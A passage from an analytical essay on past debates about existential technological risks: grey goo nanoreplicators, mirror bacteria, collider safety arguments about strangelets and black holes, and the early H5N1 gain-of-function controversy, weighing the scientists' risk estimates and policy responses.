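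Drexler based his case for danger on a separate claim, that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat anything could outcompete real ones. They could spread like pollen on the wind and reduce the living world to dust within days. He thought a laboratory accident might start this. Enthusiasts called the threat the "grey goo" problem. The physicist Freeman Dyson had raised a similar worry in a 1972 lecture, according to Freitas and Merkle.

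Popular accounts soon combined the two claims. Drexler's 69 billion machines float in a bottle of chemicals prepared for them, but when the magazine Compute! (1987) repeated his calculation, it described the machines as copying themselves out of "air or mud".

### Energy, materials and waste heat

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to work out how fast such machines could really consume the living world. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, starts from a machine smaller and faster than Drexler's, with about 70 million atoms and a copying time of 100 seconds. If every part starts work as soon as it is finished, the total mass grows as

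M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine (1.7 × 10^−18 kilograms), t is the time elapsed and τ is the copying time. The machines would use up the carbon in all living things, about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms, after 76 copying times, or a little over two hours.

Self-replicating nanomachines drifting on the wind at 10 meters a second would take more than three weeks to get from one release point to the far side of the Earth. This delay protects against a single accident but not against an attacker, who could cut the time to about six hours by releasing machines at 10,000 evenly spaced sites.

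A shortage of raw materials would slow them further. The designs Freitas examined contain far more sulfur than living things do, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Diamond-like machines also store more energy than the plants and animals they would be made from, so Freitas thought the machines might be unable to convert everything on chemical energy alone.

Heat sets the tightest limit on how fast the machines could multiply. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of machinery would give off about 100 megajoules. Converting all 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter would therefore release 5 × 10^23 joules, roughly what the Earth receives from the Sun in a month. If the machines released it all in a final doubling that lasted 100 seconds, his formula would put the Earth's surface at about 3,400°C, hot enough to burn the living matter they were consuming. The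 last doubling would have to take about 12 days to keep water from boiling, and about 20 months to limit warming to 4°C, which Freitas took as roughly the point at which climate monitoring would detect it immediately.

That last figure is probably too long. By Freitas's own numbers, a kilogram of wood contains only about 19 megajoules of chemical energy, and machines consuming it could not release more than that. Using 19 instead of 100 in the same formula gives about four months. The limit would also be much looser for very efficient machines. At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which Drexler considered possible in theory, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling water, though nobody had a design anywhere near that efficient.

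Freitas's limits lengthen the process from hours to months, but unlike the 1946 calculation on atmospheric ignition, they don't show that it would die out. He found only that machines replicating quickly would overheat, while slower ones could continue. He came closest to a threshold when he estimated that the machines would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of living matter a year to outpace regrowth.

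Freitas's reassurance therefore depends on people noticing the machines in time and having a defense against them. He thought early detection was possible in every case he examined, but one case left very little time. Airborne machines using sunlight and carbon dioxide would need almost two days to dim the Sun by 1%, which instruments could detect, and only about three and a half hours more to block it out. Freitas hoped that better dust monitors would find them sooner. He proposed sending up a fleet of robots that could not copy themselves, launched from a million sites and carrying nets fine enough to filter the air. This defense would require nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's.

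### Bill Joy, Prince Charles and the Royal Society

Freitas's paper is dated April 2000, the month *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that self-replication made nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because a bomb explodes only once. He proposed that people "relinquish" the most dangerous research. He also disliked the idea of a defensive shield of nanomachines, fearing it might attack the living world.

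Freitas and Merkle replied that giving up the research would make the world less safe. They expected any ban to fail, and to slow responsible groups working on defenses more than anyone else. That argument is strongest when rivals are close to building the dangerous technology. In 2000 nobody was close to building a replicator, so a pause would have given rivals little advantage.

Joy's essay brought the fear to a much wider public. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) says it introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of them, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until safety questions were settled. In 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about a swarm of escaped nanomachines. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, a law review article,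 cites a skeptical review of the novel by Dyson, whose lecture had helped start the discussion thirty years earlier.

In April 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles had asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to look into the risks of nanotechnology. They linked his concern to grey goo. The following year, he wrote that he had never used the expression and did not believe tiny robots would devour the planet. By then the government had commissioned a full study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering.

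Their report, published in July 2004, dealt with grey goo in a short annex. They had heard no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines of this kind in the foreseeable future, and they advised regulators to concentrate on nearer problems, mainly nanoparticles. Companies were already putting these into products such as sunscreens, and they might harm people who inhaled them. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* describes the safety of nanoparticles as the only issue in nanotechnology policy on which a broad consensus was forming. So although the inquiry followed headlines about grey goo, it was useful mainly for its work on nanoparticles, which do not copy themselves.

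### Smalley against Drexler

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers could never work, for two reasons. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, was that an assembler's arms would not all fit around the site of a reaction. All the atoms near the site affect the outcome, so the assembler would have to control perhaps a dozen of them at once. The second was that the arms would also be made of atoms, which would tend to stick to the atoms they were holding.

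Drexler replied in an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003. He said he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would press whole reactive molecules together, which would then react by ordinary chemistry, much as they do in enzymes. The ribosomes in every cell build proteins one unit at a time by following genetic instructions, without using fat or sticky fingers.

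Smalley used the comparison against Drexler. Enzymes and ribosomes work in water, he wrote, and chemistry in water cannot produce a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler answered that his factories would use neither water nor enzymes, and would control reactions by holding the molecules firmly in position. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended. He ended by accusing Drexler and his allies of having "scared our children".

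Drexler and Smalley each had a good point, but about different machines. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build things to order, but not that a dry machine could build diamond, let alone a copy of itself. In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho at Cornell University used the tip of a microscope to pick up a single molecule of carbon monoxide and bond it to an iron atom. Smalley's objection that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat or too sticky to position atoms therefore doesn't always hold. But Lee and Ho's instrument was enormously larger than the molecule, and it worked at temperatures close to absolute zero.

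### A factory that cannot run away

By 2004 Drexler no longer thought that nanotechnology needed free-living replicators. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", published that summer in the journal *Nanotechnology*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that a fixed factory would be simpler and more productive. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, describes a desktop version. Tiny machines fastened in place would make small parts, larger machines would join these into bigger parts, and a complete product would come out after hours or days.

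Such a factory could make the parts for a second factory, so production could still grow exponentially. But none of its machines could move about, collect fuel or materials from nature, or work without outside power and instructions. Some earlier replicator designs also depended on outside supplies. Freitas and Merkle show one that floats in a bath of special chemicals, which provides all its fuel and materials.

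To become grey goo, a machine would have to move around, chemically digest wood, leaves and flesh, find energy in the wild, and carry a complete set of instructions, none of which would be useful to a manufacturer. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that a runaway replicator could only come from a deliberate and very difficult project, and that governments should forbid it. They worried more about ordinary weapons made with nanotechnology, which would be easier to build and attract more funding. Freitas had likewise judged in 2000 that such machines were "highly unlikely" to arise purely by accident. Drexler, who in 1986 had warned of a simple laboratory accident, told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

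People dismissed grey goo for three different reasons. Smalley argued that self-replicating nanomachines were impossible, Phoenix and Drexler argued that they were unnecessary for manufacturing, and the Royal Society said that nobody could build them yet.

The evidence best supports the view that self-replicating nanomachines cannot yet be built. More than twenty years after the warnings of 1986–2004, nobody has made a machine that assembles a copy of itself atom by atom, even in a bath of prepared chemicals.

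The claim that manufacturers would not need self-replicating nanomachines is also convincing. That lack of need makes an accident much less likely, but someone might still build a replicator as a weapon and then be unable to stop it.

The weakest argument against the warning is that self-replicating nanomachines are impossible. Bacteria copy themselves from molecular parts, so physics permits self-replication at that scale, and Smalley's objections applied to particular ways of doing the chemistry. A committee of the US National Research Council said more cautiously in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing systems would be able to do. Nobody built the machines, so the warning lost its relevance before anyone had refuted it.

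### Bacteria in the mirror

Like self-replicating nanomachines, bacteria made of mirror-image molecules would copy themselves, but nobody has built them and hardly anyone needs them. Unlike the nanomachines, they could be based on a working design, that of ordinary bacteria.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life almost exclusively uses left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. *Mirror life* would be an organism in which all of these molecules were reversed.

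In December 2024, 38 scientists from several countries published a warning in *Science*, along with a long technical report. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) summarizes the argument. A mirror bacterium should function normally, since its parts would fit one another as the parts of an ordinary bacterium do, but they would fit poorly with the molecules of other organisms. Immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses that kill bacteria have to attach to those molecules. Mirror bacteria might therefore escape many of the defenses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check in people, animals and plants.

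An ordinary bacterium in soil or water has a reproduction number, R, of about one. It leaves on average about one surviving descendant, because most of its offspring starve or are eaten or infected. Mirror bacteria would probably find less food, since much of what living things produce would have the wrong handedness. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* the experts' reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that a lack of predators could make up for a shortage of food. The warning depends on whether that balance keeps R above one. If it does, the bacteria could spread permanently, like an invasive species, and vaccination could not protect wild ecosystems such as forests.

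This cannot be tested against any example in nature. WHO notes that mirror life cannot arise from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. In the dispute over recombinant DNA, biologists could point to the millions of people who had already received the monkey virus SV40 in polio vaccine, but no one has ever been exposed to a mirror bacterium.

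### How the scientists could warn so early

Scientists have known about the danger in outline since at least 1992, when a letter to *Science* pointed out that mirror organisms would have built-in protection against attack by normal life. Funders nevertheless saw them as an interesting challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, totaling nearly $4 million, to researchers who hoped to build mirror cells and use them safely, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that some of those researchers later changed their minds and joined the 2024 warning.

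One of them, the biochemist Kate Adamala, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could list the steps still needed to make a mirror cell, and that none depended on a breakthrough that might never come. Drexler could not have made such a list for his replicator. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research organization RAND, estimates that scientists might make a mirror cell in 10 to 30 years.

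Unlike the biologists who worried about recombinant DNA in 1971, they could also predict a good deal about the organism without making it. The laws of chemistry are almost exactly the same for left- and right-handed molecules, so a mirror copy of a known bacterium should grow and divide just as the original does on nutrients that have no handedness. Immunologists already know how the body recognizes ordinary bacteria, and can examine which of those mechanisms depend on handedness.

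Few people had much to lose by speaking up, either. WHO sees little benefit in mirror bacteria beyond satisfying curiosity. Their most practical use would be to manufacture mirror molecules, and chemists could probably make enough of those without them. No industry has developed around mirror bacteria, and the scientists who issued the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to create them.

### What critics dispute

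David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the danger from mirror organisms has been exaggerated. In the BBC Science Focus article *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, he said that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He argues that several common antibiotics work regardless of molecular handedness, and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. He expects mirror organisms to be far less virulent than drug-resistant germs that evolve naturally or jump from animals to people.

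His point about immunity is more serious, because the 2024 warning relies heavily on mirror bacteria evading immune defenses, and there is little direct evidence that they would. Other researchers have pointed out that some of the sugars immune systems use to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones also vary in handedness between species. But an immune response to a protein fragment does not show that the body could clear an infection by living bacteria.

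Perrin's argument about antibiotics is less reassuring. Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. The WHO agrees that new drugs should be possible, but doubts that anyone could make and distribute enough of them quickly. Drugs for people also wouldn't protect wild plants and animals.

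Researchers can test much of this without making a mirror bacterium. They can expose immune cells to mirror molecules, or test antibiotics against mirror versions of their targets. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre, told Ireland that such work "shouldn't be hard", and the Centre is offering grants for it. The results could considerably weaken the warning or make it much harder to dismiss.

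### Decisions up to late 2026

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) argued that nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It supported continued research on mirror molecules for medicine and on building ordinary cells from scratch. In February 2025, participants in the anniversary meeting at Asilomar signed a similar entreaty. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

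In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) see a rare chance to stop a global threat before it exists. According to an article in Think Global Health, scientists' self-restraint will not be enough, because it is hard to see how anyone could stop a determined attacker once the technology is ready. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, quoted by the United Nations University, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low but those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high".

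Several funders in the United States have said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life. UK Research and Innovation, the British government's main research funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* also covers mirror life, and requires researchers to assess and justify the risks, but does not forbid the work.

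The firmest rule so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), which prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A footnote adds that this research includes creating mirror organisms. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar oversight, and it acknowledges that stopping such research nationwide would take new legislation.

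Nearly everyone involved agrees about the finished organism, but not about the steps before it. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, which could make useful mirror proteins in a test tube but would also be an essential part of a mirror cell. WHO reports that some scientists regard it as a red line. Fady would rather nobody made one, though he could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, argued for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping global rules, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote a later warning and founded a company that works on mirror proteins, wants research to stop well before the organism. He told BBC Science Focus that if only the last step is forbidden, going even slightly past the limit leaves the world at risk.

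## Whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth, 1999–2010

In the summer of 1999, physicists were about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York. Unlike mirror bacteria and self-replicating nanomachines, which nobody has yet built, the collider was finished. It would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light, and some people feared it would destroy the Earth.

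That July, *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner, who worried that the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes were not credible. He added that the collisions might produce "strangelets", lumps of a new form of matter, but called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes how this reply, which was meant to calm the fear of black holes, started a fear of strangelets. Within weeks the *Sunday Times* in London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

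### Three feared disasters

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues quickly dismissed the possibility that collisions would create a black hole. An object becomes a black hole when the ratio 2GM/Rc² reaches one, where G is the gravitational constant, M the object's mass, R its radius and c the speed of light. Even if all the energy of a RHIC collision ended up in the smallest possible space, the ratio would be about 10^−22.

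The second fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, and a violent enough collision might drop a tiny region into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Strangelets worried the reviewers most. Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks, but some physicists had suggested that matter also containing strange quarks might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A lump of such matter, called a strangelet, would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus if the lump was negatively charged. It would become positive, then capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another nucleus, so the process would sustain itself. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that a strangelet weighing about 0.3 billionths of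 a gram would sink to the center of the Earth and might eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100 meters in radius.

For a strangelet to destroy the Earth, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and lumps small enough for a collider to make would have to last until they came to rest. Their most stable charge would have to be negative, because a positive strangelet would collect electrons and behave like a harmless ordinary atom. The collider would also have to make one. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely. Strangelets would be cold and fragile, so making one in such a hot collision would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. By a deliberately generous estimate, it would take about 10^46 collisions to produce one dangerous strangelet, and RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years.

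### The Moon as evidence

The theory of strange matter was incomplete, so physicists also looked for evidence that depended less on it. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei that strike the Moon's rocky surface directly because it has no atmosphere. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei had happened there at energies that earlier accelerators had reached, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

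But when a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, the debris flies onward at high speed, and any strangelet in it would probably break up in further collisions. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest and survive. To allow for this, Jaffe and colleagues assumed that a strangelet made on the Moon was a million times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC. The 10^28 collisions then count as only 10^22. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions by 10^22 gives an upper limit on the risk of 2 × 10^−11.

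Other assumptions give much weaker limits. "Gold" in the table includes all similarly heavy nuclei.

| Collisions on the Moon | Number in 5 billion years | Upper limit on risk during RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Iron with iron, at earlier accelerators' energies | 10^28 | 2 × 10^−11 |
| Gold with iron, at earlier accelerators' energies | 10^23 | 2 × 10^−6 |
| Iron with iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^22 | 10^−5 |
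| Gold with iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^17 | None |

The closest match to RHIC gives no limit, because very heavy nuclei are rare among cosmic rays. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row, since theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and that iron is nearly as good as gold for making them. Their case for safety rested mainly on theory, and they admitted that none of the limits based on observation alone would hold under the worst assumptions.

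Dar and colleagues considered natural head-on collisions, which occur when two cosmic rays meet in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift until the surrounding gas formed a star, then consume the star in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in each galaxy, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet must be below 10^−19 per collision, or 2 × 10^−8 over RHIC's ten years. This argument also does not rule out a strangelet that lasts long enough to do harm on Earth but decays during the millions of years before a star forms.

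### How small a risk is small enough

Dar and colleagues called their limit "safe and stringent" and wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this was a mistake, because the limit would allow the Earth's destruction to be almost certain by the end of that time.

Adrian Kent, a physicist at the University of Cambridge, stressed that an upper limit on the risk is not an estimate of it. The true risk might well be zero, and is zero if current theory is right. But anyone who relies on the limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high. A 2 × 10^−8 chance of killing six billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths, and a 10^−5 chance, the weakest of the Moon limits, amounts to 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that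 was certain to kill 120 people.

The first version of the Brookhaven report had implied an even weaker limit, about 10^−4 (one in 10,000), and described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, Jaffe and his colleagues removed the phrase. They also refined the calculation, which lowered the limit to 10^−5 (one in 100,000). Kent complained that the government had approved RHIC based partly on the first version, and that Brookhaven's website still linked to it in 2003. Kent himself published the weakest limit at twice its correct value, an error he corrected in 2015.

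Kent then asked what level of risk would be acceptable. Keeping the expected number of deaths below one requires a risk below about 1.6 × 10^−10. British rules for nuclear waste were stricter and called for further precautions if an accident that would typically kill about five people had more than a one-in-a-million chance of happening per year. Scaling that limit to the world's population gives 10^−15 per year. If future generations count equally, and ten billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, the limit falls to 10^−22.

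Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova limit, told *New Scientist* it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Others proposed an "asteroid test", which would accept any artificial risk below the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, roughly one in a billion per year. (Compton's reported limit for the atomic bomb was 3,000 times higher.) Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one, and that people may be able to deflect asteroids anyway. He conceded that the benefits of research could justify some risk, but said physicists should then argue for those benefits instead of calling the risk negligible.

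Kent's point about expected deaths is hard to answer. It means that the limits from the Moon and supernovae were not reassuring enough by themselves, though, as he acknowledged, it does not affect the theoretical case. His strictest limit is much more debatable. It depends on a guess about humanity's next billion years, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that a risk is as small as 10^−22.

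### Black holes at CERN

Concern about black holes returned with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European physics laboratory CERN was building near Geneva. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory had undermined the assumptions Wilczek had relied on to dismiss that concern. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might then make microscopic black holes.

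CERN commissioned a review from five physicists, four of them its own employees. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of the LHC's whole program about 100,000 times on Earth, and about 10^31 times in the visible universe. As at RHIC, however, a collider might leave its products moving slowly, whereas most of those from cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth. The reviewers therefore gave three arguments, each of which would still apply if the previous one failed:

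- Microscopic black holes should evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation. Most physicists expect this, but nobody has observed it.
- If they did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. Charged black holes from cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and Sun long ago, with no visible effect.
- If they somehow lost their charge as well, very dense stars would still have stopped them. Either they grow so slowly that the Earth has billions of years left, or they would have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

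The first two arguments are linked in a way that strengthens the case for safety. A black hole would lose its charge by a process much like Hawking radiation, so if physicists are wrong about Hawking radiation, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too. The black holes would then keep their charge, and the Earth's survival would show that they are harmless.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

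Michelangelo Mangano, one of the CERN reviewers, spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). It is very hard to be that sure of any argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this old worry, which Bridgman had raised about the atmosphere in 1946, into a formula. A safety report gives the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full probability is

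P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 10^−9, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk would be 10^−4 if it were. The total is then

10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−4 × 0.001 ≈ 10^−7

This is about a hundred times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Lowering the report's estimate from 10^−9 to 10^−40 would make almost no difference.

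A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that something is wrong. They also cite the Castle Bravo nuclear test, where experts left out an important reaction.

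Discover's *Talking About LHC Safety* mocks worrying about every imaginable disaster, since that would mean giving up even a jar of tomato sauce. Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection about dropping a pencil. They reply that we have no more reason to think dropping it would end the world than to think holding on to it would, so the two possibilities cancel out. A collider is different because physicists have described specific ways it might cause a disaster.

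The best reply is that the risk can still be low even if the argument is flawed. A mistake in a proof that strangelets are harmless does not make strangelets any more likely to exist. Anders Sandberg, one of the three authors, later wrote in *Dampening theoretical noise by arguing backwards* that if an argument fails, the risk is usually close to what people would have thought without it. Someone who already put the chance of a strangelet disaster at 10^−9, because it requires several unlikely things at once, should add only about 10^−12 to the argument's risk estimate to allow for a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed.

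This reply greatly weakens the case against the LHC. Ord and colleagues assumed an acceptable limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed. They calculated that the chance of disaster if it was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, but even 0.15% seems high for a mechanism with no evidence behind it. Still, the initial guess also depends on physics that may be wrong, as Wilczek's view of black holes did. Separate arguments help more than a smaller probability estimate from a single argument, which is why Ord and colleagues praised the layered case about black holes.

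### Why survival is weak evidence

The cosmic-ray argument has another possible weakness, called *observer selection*. Even if most planets like Earth had been destroyed, any observers would live on one that survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, wrote that Earth's survival does not even seem to rule out catastrophes that strike every 10,000 years on average. The Moon's survival is better evidence, but it may have the same weakness, because the Moon's conversion to strange matter might have released enough energy to kill everyone on Earth.

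Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by looking at objects whose destruction people would have survived. The other planets in the solar system have not become black holes or strange matter, and neither have the planets astronomers have seen passing in front of distant stars. Many stars have survived for more than ten billion years.

Vacuum decay needs a different test, because it would arrive at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. Jaffe and colleagues had used a count of past cosmic-ray collisions to put its risk at RHIC below 2 × 10^−26 for gold, but that limit took people's existence as evidence that no such decay had reached Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's formation date instead. If decay were frequent, few regions of space would last long enough for late planets to form, and most observers would live on early ones. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1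 billion years after the Big Bang. They compared this date with estimates of when habitable planets form and concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. They assumed that natural processes trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, which puts the accelerator risk below 10^−12 per year.

Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this reasoning works only for a catastrophe that can ruin a region before its planets form, which vacuum decay can do but a passing strangelet cannot. In the longer version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the age argument only for vacuum decay. Kent also thought the factor of 1,000 should be 10 on cautious assumptions.

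For vacuum decay, though, the factor should be far larger than either. Ellis and colleagues estimate that the universe repeats the LHC's entire program about 3 × 10^13 times a second. If all those collisions together destroy a given place less than once in a billion years, the risk from one LHC program is below about 10^−30. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that unobservable catastrophes do not bias estimates drawn from the historical record. If he is right, the original limits do not need this correction.

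RHIC operated for a quarter of a century, as Dunlop and Fischer (2026) recount in *The many lives of RHIC*. The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that RHIC was safe, because nobody would have survived to observe one (an observer selection effect), but RHIC's measurements are much better evidence. Particles came out of the collisions in the proportions that a simple model of hot matter predicts. Ellis and colleagues used those results to argue that the LHC would be even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. Kent had wanted physicists to gather similar evidence before running RHIC in full, starting with cautious experiments to test whether they understood the collisions.

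## Gain-of-function research on dangerous pathogens, 2011–2026

In 2011 two groups of virologists altered H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that the virus would infect a laboratory worker and then spread between people as it did between ferrets. This scenario required no new physics, unlike a disaster caused by strangelets, which nobody has ever seen. Influenza has caused a pandemic about every 30 years over the past century.

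H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, most of whom were infected by birds. It seldom passed from one person to another, so its reproduction number R in people was far below one. Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, wanted to know whether R could rise above one. They used ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, both groups were looking for genetic markers of spread between mammals, which health officials could then watch for in wild viruses. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that Fouchier's mutations already existed in natural bird flu strains, though not all in the same strain. Some wild strains might therefore already have been partway to spreading between mammals.

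### The dispute over publication

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Two of his main critics, Lipsitch and Inglesby, later quoted this against him in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

The US government had funded both projects, and its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed the papers before publication. The board feared that someone could use them to make a weapon. In December it recommended that the journals leave out the methods and that only approved researchers receive them, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

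In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread better among mammals. They ended it a year later, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts. Paul Berg's group had also asked for a voluntary pause in 1974. Berg was unsure whether his own work was safe, whereas the flu researchers defended theirs as safe and important even while they paused it.

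Fouchier meanwhile gave a milder account of his virus, saying that it spread less readily than seasonal flu and that no ferret had died after catching it through the air. Michael Imperiale, the Michigan microbiologist on the advisory board, complained that the paper had led him to believe that ferrets infected this way had died. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both were published in full by June.

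The reassurance about lethality was based on weak evidence. Only six ferrets had caught the engineered virus through the air. All six survived, but Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated that this result is compatible with a true death rate as high as 46%.

### What the experiments could teach

The experiments showed that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals with only a few mutations, which was hard to establish any other way. Supporters also expected practical benefits. Fouchier cited *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* (Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues, 2014) on how such work helps with choosing vaccine viruses and preparing for pandemics. Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported sending teams to Cambodia because H5N1 samples there carried mutations seen in the ferret experiments.

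Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who directed a health security center, doubted that such warnings were reliable. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014), they argued that a mutation's effect depends heavily on the rest of the virus's genes. The 2009 flu strain caused a pandemic without one mutation that virologists had long treated as a danger sign. When that mutation did appear in some samples of the strain, it made them neither more harmful nor more transmissible. Nobody had identified a pandemic flu virus before its pandemic began, so nobody could show that the lists of mutations improved predictions.

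They also objected to comparing the experiments with doing nothing, because the money could pay for other flu research, which might also produce unexpected benefits. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, treated comparison with such alternatives as an ethical requirement. The Nuremberg Code, the standard for medical experiments on people drawn up after the Second World War, allows researchers to endanger lives only for a sufficient benefit that no safer method can provide.

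Three years later, Adam, Magee and colleagues concluded in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (2017) that the expected benefits had not yet appeared. Basic research often takes more than three years to produce practical benefits, so their conclusion is stronger evidence against the promise of quick gains than against the research itself.

### The accidents of 2014

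In June 2014 the CDC disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax bacteria that colleagues believed they had killed. In July it reported that one of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to another government laboratory. That month, workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). None of these incidents made anyone ill, but they embarrassed institutions that were supposed to set the standard for laboratory safety.

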